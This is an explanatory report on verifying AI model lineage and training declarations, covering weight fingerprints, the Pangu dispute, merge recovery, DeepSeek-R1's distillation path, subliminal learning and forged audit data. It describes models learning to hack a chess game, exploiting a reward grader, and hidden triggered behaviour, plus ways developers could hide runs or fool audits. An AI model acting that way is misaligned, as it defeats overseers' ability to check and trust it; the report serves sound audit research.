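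Other measures don't depend on the order. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use the standard deviation of the weights in each attention matrix. Every layer has four such matrices, called query, key, value and output. For one type of matrix, $M$, in a model with $L$ layers, the standard deviations form a sequence

$$S^M = (\sigma_1^M, \sigma_2^M, \dots, \sigma_L^M)$$

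They rescale each sequence to have mean 0 and variance 1, then compute the correlation between the two models' sequences. A correlation of 1 means the standard deviations rise and fall together from the first layer to the last. If one model has fewer layers, they stretch its sequence by interpolation.

Singular values describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Any matrix can be written as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain the directions and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values. Reordering or rotating the rows changes $U$ but not $\Sigma$. For example, swapping the rows of

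$$\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\3&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The cosine similarity between these two matrices is 0, but both have singular values of 3 and 1, and their entries have the same standard deviation.

The pattern of singular values seems to form mostly during pre-training. In *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a single exponent to describe how quickly the largest values fall off. The exponent was about 2.85 for both Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which another developer made by training Llama 3.1 further. Llama 2's exponent was clearly different. The exponent therefore helps to identify a model's family, but it is of little use for checking any training after the base model.

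### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

A dispute in July 2025 showed how hard it can be to interpret one of these scores. Huawei had just released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Yoon and colleagues, writing as the Honest AGI Community, accused Huawei of copying Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling" it, which means using its weights to build a mixture-of-experts model and then training that further.

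The main evidence was the correlation between the two models' standard deviations. It was 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the key matrices, 0.939 for the value matrices and 0.973 for the output matrices, an average of 0.927.

Unrelated models don't score 0 on this measure, because their standard deviations can follow similar trends through the layers. In the accusers' comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen family scored between 0.4 and 0.9. How strongly a score of 0.927 supports the accusation depends on how often unrelated models score that high, which depends on how widely their scores vary.

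Twelve models form 66 pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that scores for unrelated pairs follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the chance that any of the 66 pairs reaches 0.927 is less than one in a thousand. If it is 0.2, about one pair in 60 will score that high by chance, so we would expect about one among the 66.

Later research on the measure had mixed results. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, found that its scores for independently trained models overlapped substantially with those for models of different sizes from the same series, even around a cut-off of 0.92. They had rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.927. Zhang and Goldstein report that the measure was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench, a public benchmark for recognising derived models.

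Chen and colleagues separated the two groups better with a measure they call Trace, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared singular values. If the weights in a matrix average zero, Trace equals their standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of weights, and correlation ignores constant factors. The improvement therefore probably comes from adding each layer's three feed-forward matrices to the four attention matrices.

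That supports the accusers, who had also plotted the feed-forward matrices and found that Pangu's closely resembled Qwen's. They showed that Qwen1.5-MoE, an openly upcycled model, had kept a pattern similar to its parent's. Huawei's released code also contained the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported on TMTPost.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation the next day, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab said it had trained Pangu from scratch on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It acknowledged using other open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. That could explain the copyright notice, since a developer can reuse another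 company's code without using its weights.

The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, although The Decoder found an archived copy. Zhang and Goldstein, who included Pangu in a comparison of 25 models, list it as "of unclear origin". The correlation was a good reason to investigate further, but it used only one number per matrix. Comparing individual weights would be a stronger test.

### Calculating the probability of a chance match

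Zhang and Goldstein designed such a test, which calculates how likely a match would be if the models were unrelated. It starts with the embeddings, the list of $n$ numbers that a model stores for each token in its vocabulary:

1. Select the tokens that both models have in their vocabularies.
2. Find the rotation or reflection, $U$, that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's.
3. Find the reordering of the $n$ dimensions, $P$, that is closest to $U$. Measure how close it is with the score $c = \mathrm{Tr}(PU^\top)$, which is $n$ for a perfect match.
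4. Estimate the probability of a score this high by chance as $p \approx n!\,e^{-c^2/2}$. The factor $n!$ allows for the number of reorderings that the search could have chosen.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B, for which $n = 896$. They deleted its embeddings, switched to a different vocabulary and trained new embeddings from scratch while continuing to train the rest of the model. Since $\ln(896!) \approx 5199$, $p$ falls below 1 only when the score exceeds about $\sqrt{2 \times 5199} \approx 102$. After 1.6 billion tokens of training, the score was 94.5, so there was no significant match. After 12 billion, it was 325.9, which gives a $p$ of about $10^{-20806}$. The new embeddings had lined up with the deleted ones because the other weights still came from Qwen.

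Such a tiny number isn't the method's real error rate, because it is calculated as if $U$ were completely random for unrelated models and the data and program had no mistakes. The method did classify every LeaFBench case correctly, however. It also showed that SOLAR-10.7B, a 48-layer model, was made by joining the first 24 and last 24 layers of the 32-layer Mistral 7B and then training the result further.

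Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet determine which of several related models are most closely related. In the running example, it could show that F is related to E, but not whether F came directly from E or through the undeclared checkpoint H.

### *modelDNA*

The *modelDNA* tool, released in July 2026, combines several measures and is designed to avoid false accusations. Downloading a model with 7 billion weights takes about 15 GB, but the tool reads only 100 to 300 MB of it, in about two minutes:

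1. It reads the file headers to find each matrix. It then hashes a fixed seed with the matrix's role and layer number to choose 32 blocks of 16,384 weights. The choice doesn't depend on the weights themselves, so the tool samples the same positions in every model of the same shape.
2. It compares the samples with those of 37 base models in four ways: cosine similarity, standard deviations, singular values, and the small one-dimensional tensors that hold normalisation weights and biases.
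3. A statistical model turns the four results into a probability of shared lineage. If the tool can't compute one of them, it substitutes the average for unrelated models, so missing data doesn't count as evidence of a match.
4. It reports a match at a probability of 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it describes the evidence as "suggestive, not conclusive".

The benchmark contains 15 public models whose publishers had documented their parents. The developers set aside two that they didn't expect the tool to resolve, and compared the other 13 with eight candidate parents. The tool ranked the right parent first all 13 times, with a probability of at least 0.943. It found no matches among 107 "hard negatives", pairs of models from different families. The highest-scoring pair reached 0.66, which the tool would have classed as inconclusive.

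The benchmark is small, as its developers acknowledge. Finding no false positives in 107 pairs would be consistent with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.8% at 95% confidence, even if the pairs were independent. At that rate, checking an unrelated model against all 37 bases would produce about one false match on average. The pairs aren't fully independent, because the same models appear in many of them.

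The tool sometimes found the right family but the wrong relationship. It classified Nous-Hermes as a quantised copy of Llama 2 because fine-tuning had noticeably changed so few of its values. It reported no match for SOLAR, one of the two models set aside, because the number of layers had changed. The other was a 4-bit copy in a format the tool can't unpack, so it gave no verdict, although the measures it could compute still ranked the true parent first.

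The false-positive test left out wrong parents from the same family because those models really are related, but they are the difficult cases for a lineage audit. For example, a developer who hides a run between E and F still declares the correct family. When two related candidates have nearly the same probability, the tool reports a tie. A determined developer can also weaken any evidence of this kind by deliberately altering the weights.

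### Recovering the recipe of a merge

An auditor who has a merge's parents and its recipe can recompute the merged model exactly. *modelDNA* can also estimate an undisclosed recipe, because most merging methods add up the parents' weights in fixed proportions. It samples weights at the same positions in every model, so the samples combine in the same proportions as the full weights.

Let $y$ be the sample from the merged model and $x_0, \dots, x_k$ the samples from the candidate parents, with their common base as $x_0$. The aim is to find proportions $\alpha_i$ such that

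$$y \approx \sum_{i=0}^{k} \alpha_i x_i, \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \alpha_i = 1$$

The proportions also sum to one for merges that add fine-tuning changes to a base model $B$. The formula $B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$ equals $(1 - \sum_i \lambda_i)B + \sum_i \lambda_i W_i$, so the base's proportion is one minus the sum of the others.

Fitting the first equation without the second gives unreliable results. Fine-tuned versions of one base have cosine similarities above 0.99, so many different mixtures fit almost equally well. Substituting $\alpha_0 = 1 - \sum_{i\ge1}\alpha_i$ removes the part that they share:

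$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i (x_i - x_0)$$

Each difference $x_i - x_0$ is the change made by one fine-tuning run, known as a task vector. If $D$ is the matrix with these differences as its columns, least squares chooses the $\alpha$ that minimises $\lVert y - x_0 - D\alpha \rVert^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D^\top D\,\alpha = D^\top (y - x_0)$$

Task vectors from separate runs are usually almost perpendicular, so this equation has a stable solution.

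Suppose the base has the weights (10, 10), one fine-tuned model has (10.1, 10), another has (10, 10.2), and the merged model has (10.06, 10.08). Subtracting the base leaves task vectors of (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.2), and a merged change of (0.06, 0.08). The proportions are therefore 0.06/0.1 = 0.6 and 0.08/0.2 = 0.4.

Any relative of the base will fit fairly well, so a close fit doesn't prove that a model is a merge. The tool instead measures how much fitting a mixture of parents reduces the error left by the best single parent. The reduction is nearly 100% for an exact merge and around 40% for a merge with later fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that isn't a merge can reach about 25% by chance, so the tool labels a model a merge only if the reduction is at least 30%.

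The developers tested the method on three models whose histories were public:

| Model | Published history | Recovered proportions | Error removed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralPipe-7B | Merge of two models, in proportions that vary by layer | 0.644 and 0.356 overall | 78% | Merge |
| Monarch-7B | Merge of three models: 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 | 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291 | 21.9% | Ambiguous |
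| AlphaMonarch-7B | Descendant of Monarch-7B | 1.000 for Monarch-7B and about 0 for two decoys | About 0% | Single parent |

For NeuralPipe, the tool also fitted each layer separately. The results correlated with the published proportions at 0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the feed-forward matrices.

The proportions for Monarch were all within 0.011 of the published values, but the tool did not classify it as a merge. The merging method had randomly dropped some of the fine-tuning changes, which added noise. The task vectors of two parents also had a correlation of 0.987, which made their contributions hard to tell apart.

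The result depends on having the right candidates. When the developers gave the tool AlphaMonarch's grandparents but not Monarch, it assigned one grandparent a share of 0.44. The tool did not classify the model as a merge, but a reader who saw only the proportions might have mistaken them for a merge recipe.

### Reconstructing whole family trees

Reconstructing a family tree of models requires finding which models are linked and which model in each pair is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds both without using the weights. The method therefore suits models available only through an online service, as long as the service reports the probabilities that its model assigns to a given text.

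Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability that it gives to correct answers for that task, and its descendants partly inherit the increase. For each task, the method measures how much higher model $m$'s average log-probability is than candidate parent $f$'s. If the differences in descending order are $\delta_{(1)}, \delta_{(2)}, \dots, \delta_{\min}$, the candidate's score is

$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|)$$

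A true parent should differ from its child on only one task, the one used for the latest fine-tuning. These invented numbers show the effect with three tasks:

| Candidate's relationship to the model | Differences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.50, 0.02, −0.01 | 0.48 |
| Grandparent | 0.50, 0.40, 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Child | 0.01, −0.02, −0.50 | −0.49 |

An algorithm then finds the tree with the highest total score.

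Ogawa and colleagues built 25 trees of seven or nine models from three base models, using seven tasks. The method identified 74.0% of parents correctly when it had examples from the actual training data, and 55.8% when it had only similar examples. Assuming that every model came directly from the root would have identified 31.7% correctly. Comparing how often the models' predictions differed, with the root known, identified 62.0% and 50.7%, respectively.

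When they used the distances between models' weights instead, they recovered every link in every tree, but not the links' directions. An auditor with access to the weights should therefore use them to find the links, and look for other evidence of direction only where needed.

The method assumes that no intermediate model is missing, that the auditor knows the root and the possible training tasks, and that there are no merges. A hidden run breaks the first assumption. If H were missing from the running example, the algorithm would still have to give F a parent and would probably choose E, the parent the developer declared. If the hidden training also used a task that wasn't on the auditor's list, its effect might not show up in the scores.

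Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, have a method that could in principle detect a missing generation. To test whether model $C$ is a child of model $P$, they construct a third model with the weights

$$\theta_\Delta = \theta_0 + \theta_P - \theta_C$$

where $\theta_0$ is the set of weights from which $P$ was trained. This third model is meant to represent what fine-tuning changed or removed. They give all three models the same test inputs and convert the responses into vectors. A small neural network, trained on pairs with known relationships, combines the vectors for $C$ and the constructed model. If $C$ is a child of $P$, the result should resemble the vector for $P$.

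In families of image classifiers, similarity fell with each generation. Typical scores were 0.83 to 0.88 for parents, 0.54 to 0.57 for grandparents, 0.39 to 0.45 for great-grandparents and less than 0.2 for unrelated models. If language models behaved the same way, F would look like E's grandchild instead of its child.

Shang and colleagues also tested 27 public language models derived from Llama 3.1 8B and 51 derived from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method recognised 97% of related pairs in the Llama family, with 2% false positives, and 99% in the Qwen family, with 1% false positives. In a separate test, they checked whether it could distinguish true parents from models falsely presented as parents. In the Llama family, a true pair scored higher than a false one 97.7% of the time.

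That is encouraging for audits, but the method needs labelled examples of parents and children as well as the parent's starting weights. In the classifier tests, each generation was a separate round of fine-tuning, usually on a new dataset. A short run of reinforcement learning might change a model too little for the classifier to detect it as a new generation.

### Whether the weights reveal the kind of training

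An auditor who has two checkpoints can subtract one from the other to see what changed. Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning often leave different patterns. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) examined seven algorithms and ten models, and found that reinforcement learning left most weights effectively unchanged. In some cases, only 5% changed.

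Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, compared public models using a stricter test of whether a 16-bit weight had changed. Their results include these:

| Starting model | Training | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | Reinforcement learning | 68.3% |

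Across all 12 reinforcement-learning runs, the share ranged from 36% to 92%. Only three supervised runs were examined, but *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports similar shares, 12% and 22%, for two more.

Much of this difference comes from rounding. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning makes many updates that are too small to change a BF16 number. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparently unchanged weights changed. They also cite a finding that the pattern mostly disappears when developers store the weights in 32 bits. The number of weights that change therefore depends on the learning rate and numerical precision as well as the training method.

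Some supervised training also changes few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports this result for supervised fine-tuning with rejection sampling, in which a model learns from its own best answers. An auditor who finds that few weights changed therefore has reason to ask about reinforcement learning, but can't conclude that it took place.

Singular values may be better evidence because they don't depend on counting tiny changes. Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning largely preserved them, while supervised fine-tuning distorted them. *ISO* (2026) reports the same contrast for two models trained from Qwen2.5-14B. Supervised training on another model's outputs concentrated its changes in the singular values 100 to 1,000 times more strongly than reinforcement learning did. Because the comparison covers only one pair of models,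 it doesn't show how much the result varies between runs.

The training algorithm can also affect how far the main directions in each matrix turn. Chen and colleagues measured this in copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same data with three algorithms. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, mainly affected the query matrices. RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its highest-scoring answers, mainly affected the feed-forward matrices. DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, had little effect on any of the matrices.

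The amount of training also affects this measure. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10% of a dataset, the alignment with the original model was 0.976, where 1 means identical directions. With the whole dataset, it was 0.889. An auditor who saw a low score wouldn't know whether a different algorithm or more data had caused it.

There is also no standard change that identifies reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same model. In one layer's query matrices, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* found that separate runs didn't move the weights in a shared direction. An auditor could look for changes in the places where reinforcement learning usually makes them, but couldn't expect to find particular values.

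Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect when supervised fine-tuning took place between the same two checkpoints. In Klear-Reasoner-8B, which had both, supervised fine-tuning left only 0.6% of the base model's weights unchanged, and reinforcement learning then left 69.5% of the fine-tuned model's weights unchanged. Comparing the last two checkpoints would reveal the usual sign of reinforcement learning, but someone who had only the base and final models would see that nearly every weight had changed, which supervised fine-tuning alone could explain.

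The running example has the same problem, because the secret reinforcement learning (E to H) comes before the declared fine-tuning (H to F). If each stage left the same share of weights unchanged as in Klear's training, and the changes were independent, about 0.4% of weights would be the same in E and F, compared with 0.6% after fine-tuning alone. The three supervised runs that Zhu and colleagues examined left between 0.6% and 18.8% of weights unchanged, so an auditor could not infer the secret stage from such a small difference. To see the effect of the reinforcement learning separately, the auditor would need H.

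## What a complete lineage record cannot prove

Suppose every digest in a lineage record matches, the continuity rule holds from the first checkpoint to the last, and the verifier reproduces every segment it re-runs. A declaration that the model had no reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks could still be false, or true but misleading. The developer may have left a run out of the record or trained on another model's outputs. The committed data may differ from its label, and users may get something other than the certified model.

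### Runs missing from the record

If the developer left a run out of the record, like the one that produced H in the running example, evidence of that run has to come from elsewhere, such as the chips, the data centres or the staff.

Baker and colleagues therefore want a verifier to establish four claims, two about declared work and two about undeclared work:

1. The declared training and deployment happened as described.
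2. The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require.
3. The known data centres did no other large-scale work.
4. There are no hidden data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that could do such work.

If all four claims are true, no large-scale computing broke the rules. Hashes and re-runs mainly test the first claim. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever claim the verifier checks least thoroughly, so even a flawless lineage record offers little protection if nobody accounts for the chips.

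Baker and colleagues focus on computing power because AI chips are easier to account for than other resources. Electricity has many other uses, and stored data and code take up little space. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the accounting could work. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and a verifier checks it, partly by re-running some of the work. The data centre then shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

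This works best for large runs. Baker and colleagues define large-scale work as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, and even 2,000 chips running for 60 days is about 2.9 million chip-hours. Reinforcement learning can take far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to make R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI Team, 2025) reports that the training and data generation took 147,000 GPU-hours, not counting the base model's pre-training. The largest part was a reinforcement-learning run on 512 GPUs for 198 hours, or about 101,000 GPU-hours.

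A data centre with 10,000 similar chips would provide 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. To notice that a run of this size was missing, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.5% of those chip-hours. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that small violations may be hard to distinguish from noise using methods based on sampling and approximation.

Tracking the chips has a similar weakness. In *Part III*, the last report in a series on hardware guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose an international registry of chip factories, AI chips and data centres. A secure processor attached to each chip would produce verifiable claims about how the chip had been used. They expect the system to work for the most powerful models, but warn that compromising even a few chips could let a developer break rules on fine-tuning or other post-training.

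They suggest thoroughly testing about one finished device in every thousand. If a factory produced 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of testing at least one would be 63%. For 512 devices, the number of GPUs in DeepSeek's run, it would be about 40%.

An auditor can also start from the public models and require each one to match a reported run. A model with no match would be evidence of undeclared training, but this check wouldn't reveal H, which was never released. Baker and colleagues add that a dishonest developer might recognise tests of its public service and manipulate the results.

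Whistleblower programs and staff interviews don't need new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a run and whether those people will talk. A short reinforcement-learning run may involve only a few engineers.

### Distillation and the lineage of DeepSeek-R1

A hidden run can influence a released model without passing on any weights. The developer in the running example could have H write the fine-tuning examples, then train E on them to produce F. E would be F's parent, a re-run would reproduce F, and the memorisation test would find the expected traces. But F would have learned to imitate H, a model trained by reinforcement learning.

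DeepSeek-R1 is a well-documented example of this kind of influence. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes five checkpoints trained after V3-Base, DeepSeek's pre-trained model. The DeepSeek-AI Team's supplement to the Nature version explains where the weights and data came from. The last column shows the share of problems solved on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

| Checkpoint | Weight parent | Training | Source of examples or grading | AIME score |
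|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | V3-Base | Reinforcement learning | Fixed rules graded its answers | 77.9% |
| Dev1 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples | R1-Zero wrote solutions; people and V3 rewrote them | 59.0% |
| Dev2 | Dev1 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed rules graded its answers | 74.0% |
| Dev3 | V3-Base | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | Dev2 wrote about 600,000; many of the rest came from V3's training data | 78.1% |
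| R1 | Dev3 | Reinforcement learning | Fixed rules, plus graders trained on human or model judgements | 79.8% |

V3 is a separate model that DeepSeek made from V3-Base by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Following only the weight links, R1 has a short history:

$$\text{V3-Base} \to \text{Dev3} \to \text{R1}$$

Adding data links, shown here as dashed arrows, reveals a longer path:

$$\text{V3-Base} \to \text{R1-Zero} \dashrightarrow \text{Dev1} \to \text{Dev2} \dashrightarrow \text{Dev3} \to \text{R1}$$

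The weight-only history leaves out R1-Zero, even though training it took more than two-thirds of the reported GPU-hours.

Dev3 shows that a true declaration can be misleading. DeepSeek made it from V3-Base by supervised fine-tuning alone, so its weights were never trained by reinforcement learning. But most of its training examples were correct answers written by Dev2, a model that was trained that way. Dev3 scored 78.1% on AIME, compared with 15.6% for V3-Base at the start of R1-Zero's training. The final stage of reinforcement learning, which produced R1, added only 1.7 points.

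Published descriptions disagree about Dev3's parent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, says DeepSeek applied the second round of fine-tuning to Dev2, the checkpoint from the first reinforcement-learning stage. Dev2 supplied the data for this round, but *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) and DeepSeek's supplement both say the training started again from V3-Base. A published digest of the starting weights would have prevented the confusion.

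DeepSeek also fine-tuned six models from the Qwen and Llama families on the same 800,000 examples. Comparing their weights would identify their families but wouldn't reveal the influence of DeepSeek's models.

An auditor could trace this influence if the lineage graph included data links. Each link should record the digest of the model that generated the data, the prompts, the filtering rules, any model that rewrote or graded the answers, and the digest of the final dataset. The method that *INTELLECT-2* used to check volunteers' answers could help confirm that the named model generated the examples. The auditor could then look for any path from a reinforcement-learning run to the released model, through weights or data.

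Even the developer may not know about some of the links that training data creates between models. The DeepSeek-AI Team reports that some web pages in V3-Base's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek didn't deliberately add such data in the final phase of pre-training. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers said that R1's success didn't depend on training on its rivals' outputs. A record of weights can't show whether this is true, and neither can hashing every web page, since a digest doesn't identify who wrote the page. For web data, a developer could realistically declare only an estimate of how much text came from other models.

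### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting generated data may not reveal everything a model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that wasn't in a strict number format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal much more often than it had before fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student through filtered numbers and reasoning.

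The effect did not appear between models with different bases, such as GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen2.5. It did appear between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the role of the shared starting point. The idea is easiest to see with squared error. Suppose both models start from the same weights and training changes the teacher's weights by a small amount, $\Delta$. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. One small step of training on the teacher's output, with learning rate $\eta$, moves the student's weights by $\eta J^\top J\Delta$. Taking the dot product of this movement with the teacher's change gives

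$$\Delta^\top(\eta J^\top J\Delta) = \eta\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding for Qwen2.5-7B. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, also found the effect in ordinary language. They used a model that preferred a particular animal to paraphrase unrelated text, and training on the paraphrases raised a student model's preference for that animal by up to 19 percentage points. The preference transferred even when the text expressed dislike of the animal.

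In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is a product of LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model by training a small adapter. The effect was strongest at intermediate adapter sizes and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also usually weakened or disappeared when the model's instructions at test time differed from those used in fine-tuning.

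Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, then found a counterexample to the claim about LoRA, in a model with 160 million weights. The effect persisted when they trained all of them. They also tested pairs of models that shared some parts of their history but not others. They counted a student as affected if its preference for the teacher's animal was higher than in any control student:

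| Teacher and student | Students affected | Median increase among affected students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Same data order, different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

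A shared starting point therefore makes the effect much stronger, but it isn't necessary. The medians overstate the typical effect for less closely related models, because they leave out the many students that weren't affected.

These experiments mostly concern simple preferences. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could also pass on cheating in a chess task that it can win only by hacking the game. They added a fixed vector to a teacher model's internal activations, which made it try to hack in every episode. The teacher then wrote number sequences, and students from the same base model learned to match its next-token probabilities. The students tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of control teachers did so in at most 7.3%.

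The teacher got this tendency from steering, not reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that every effect of a hidden run would transfer this way. In all the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, the students also showed the teachers' behaviour less strongly than the teachers did. But the chess result shows that training on number sequences can make a model more likely to cheat as an agent. An auditor should therefore ask which model generated the data, even if the data looks harmless. If that model shares a base with the released one, the auditor should also test the released model for the generator's known behaviours.

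### What the data taught

A complete lineage record cannot prove that a committed dataset is labelled correctly. A developer could commit to a reinforcement-learning environment called "mathematics" that also contains tasks requiring a command line, and its digest would still match at every audit. The label's accuracy falls under the second of Baker and colleagues' four claims, and verifying that claim requires examining the data and code.

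An honest description of training data can still be unclear. The DeepSeek-AI Team's summary of its reinforcement-learning data lists 17,000 coding prompts for algorithm problems and bug fixing combined. The accompanying text lists 17,000 algorithm problems and another 8,000 bug-fixing problems. A hash of the prompts would identify the dataset DeepSeek used, but someone would have to examine the dataset itself to find the right count.

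The bug-fixing problems come from real software projects, and tests check each solution. Whether they count as multi-step agent tasks depends on whether the model wrote a single answer or repeatedly edited files and ran the tests. To find out, an auditor would have to run the environment, or read its code and a sample of recorded attempts.

Training can also teach a model something different from what the reward's label suggests. In one DeepSeek experiment, a separate model graded answers for helpfulness. The grader's scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model being trained had learned to exploit flaws in the grader. A record of that run could correctly describe the reward as "helpfulness" without showing what the model had learned. Testing saved checkpoints would help, since the two scores diverged during the run.

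Developers may be unwilling to hand over data and models for such tests. Baker and colleagues suggest confidential computing, in which protected hardware runs an agreed test and releases only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect current versions to be hackable, so a dispute between states would require more secure hardware.

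### When a certified model fails on new data

An audit that includes tests can mislead if the developer knows the test questions in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes an attack on schemes that use zero-knowledge proofs to certify properties such as accuracy and fairness. The developer forges training data so that a model honestly trained on it passes the audit but behaves differently elsewhere. One model scored over 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on new data from the same distribution.

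No check of the lineage record would detect this attack, because the developer really does train on the committed data, so the digests match and the segments reproduce. Statistical tests that compared the forged data with the audit data didn't detect it either. Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. For some of the six, they based that judgement on the schemes' intended use of public test data, because the schemes' papers didn't fully specify the audit. The cryptography still works, but it certifies a result on one dataset, and users may take that result as a general guarantee.

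The remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. The developer commits to the model first, and the auditor then draws new examples. A model that is right 30% of the time would have about a six in a million chance of getting all ten of ten such examples right. The auditor needs new examples for each audit, because a developer who has seen the old ones could train the model to get them right.

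New data from the same distribution could still miss behaviour that depends on a rare trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student model on number sequences from a teacher that answered in French when a prompt contained a female name. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and for none with male names. An audit without female names would not detect this behaviour. Auditors could search for likely triggers, using the data links to see which models' hidden behaviours to look for.

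### The model that users get

A developer can certify one model and serve another. Luck and colleagues describe a safeguard in which the developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the certified model, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced it. Scher and Thiergart suggest comparing the weights and code inside protected hardware during both evaluation and deployment, although they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against states.

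Both checks need to cover more than the weights. Dubiński and colleagues' steered teacher had the same weights as the original model, but it tried to hack in every chess episode, while the original tried in 10.9% of them. If a company served the model with the steering vector added, its weight digest would still match the certified one. The same problem arises when a company loads an adapter beside an unchanged base model.

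Instructions can also change behaviour sharply. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a student model on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The training instructions identified the student as ChatGPT. With the same instructions at test time, the student's answers mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% when the instructions identified it as Qwen. An auditor who tested the model only with the Qwen instructions would have missed the trait, even with the right weights.

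Tools raise a similar problem. Guo and colleagues reported that R1 couldn't use tools such as search engines and calculators. A company could connect a model to a command line and write a program that feeds each result back into the model. The model could then work through a task over many steps without any change to its weights, and its lineage record would still describe the training correctly. So a declaration that a model had no reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks doesn't show that a product using it is not an agent.

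A certificate for a product should include digests of the weights, any adapters or steering vectors, the serving program, the standing instructions and the list of tools. Protected hardware could check that the company serves that exact combination. When a tool or instruction changes, the auditor would need to retest the product.

For uses outside the company's own product, an auditor would need evidence of what the chips are running. Baker and colleagues think on-chip security or devices that record traffic between chips might make it possible to monitor even small deployments. They consider power sensors unlikely to be reliable for this, because a small deployment's power use could fall within the measurement error.
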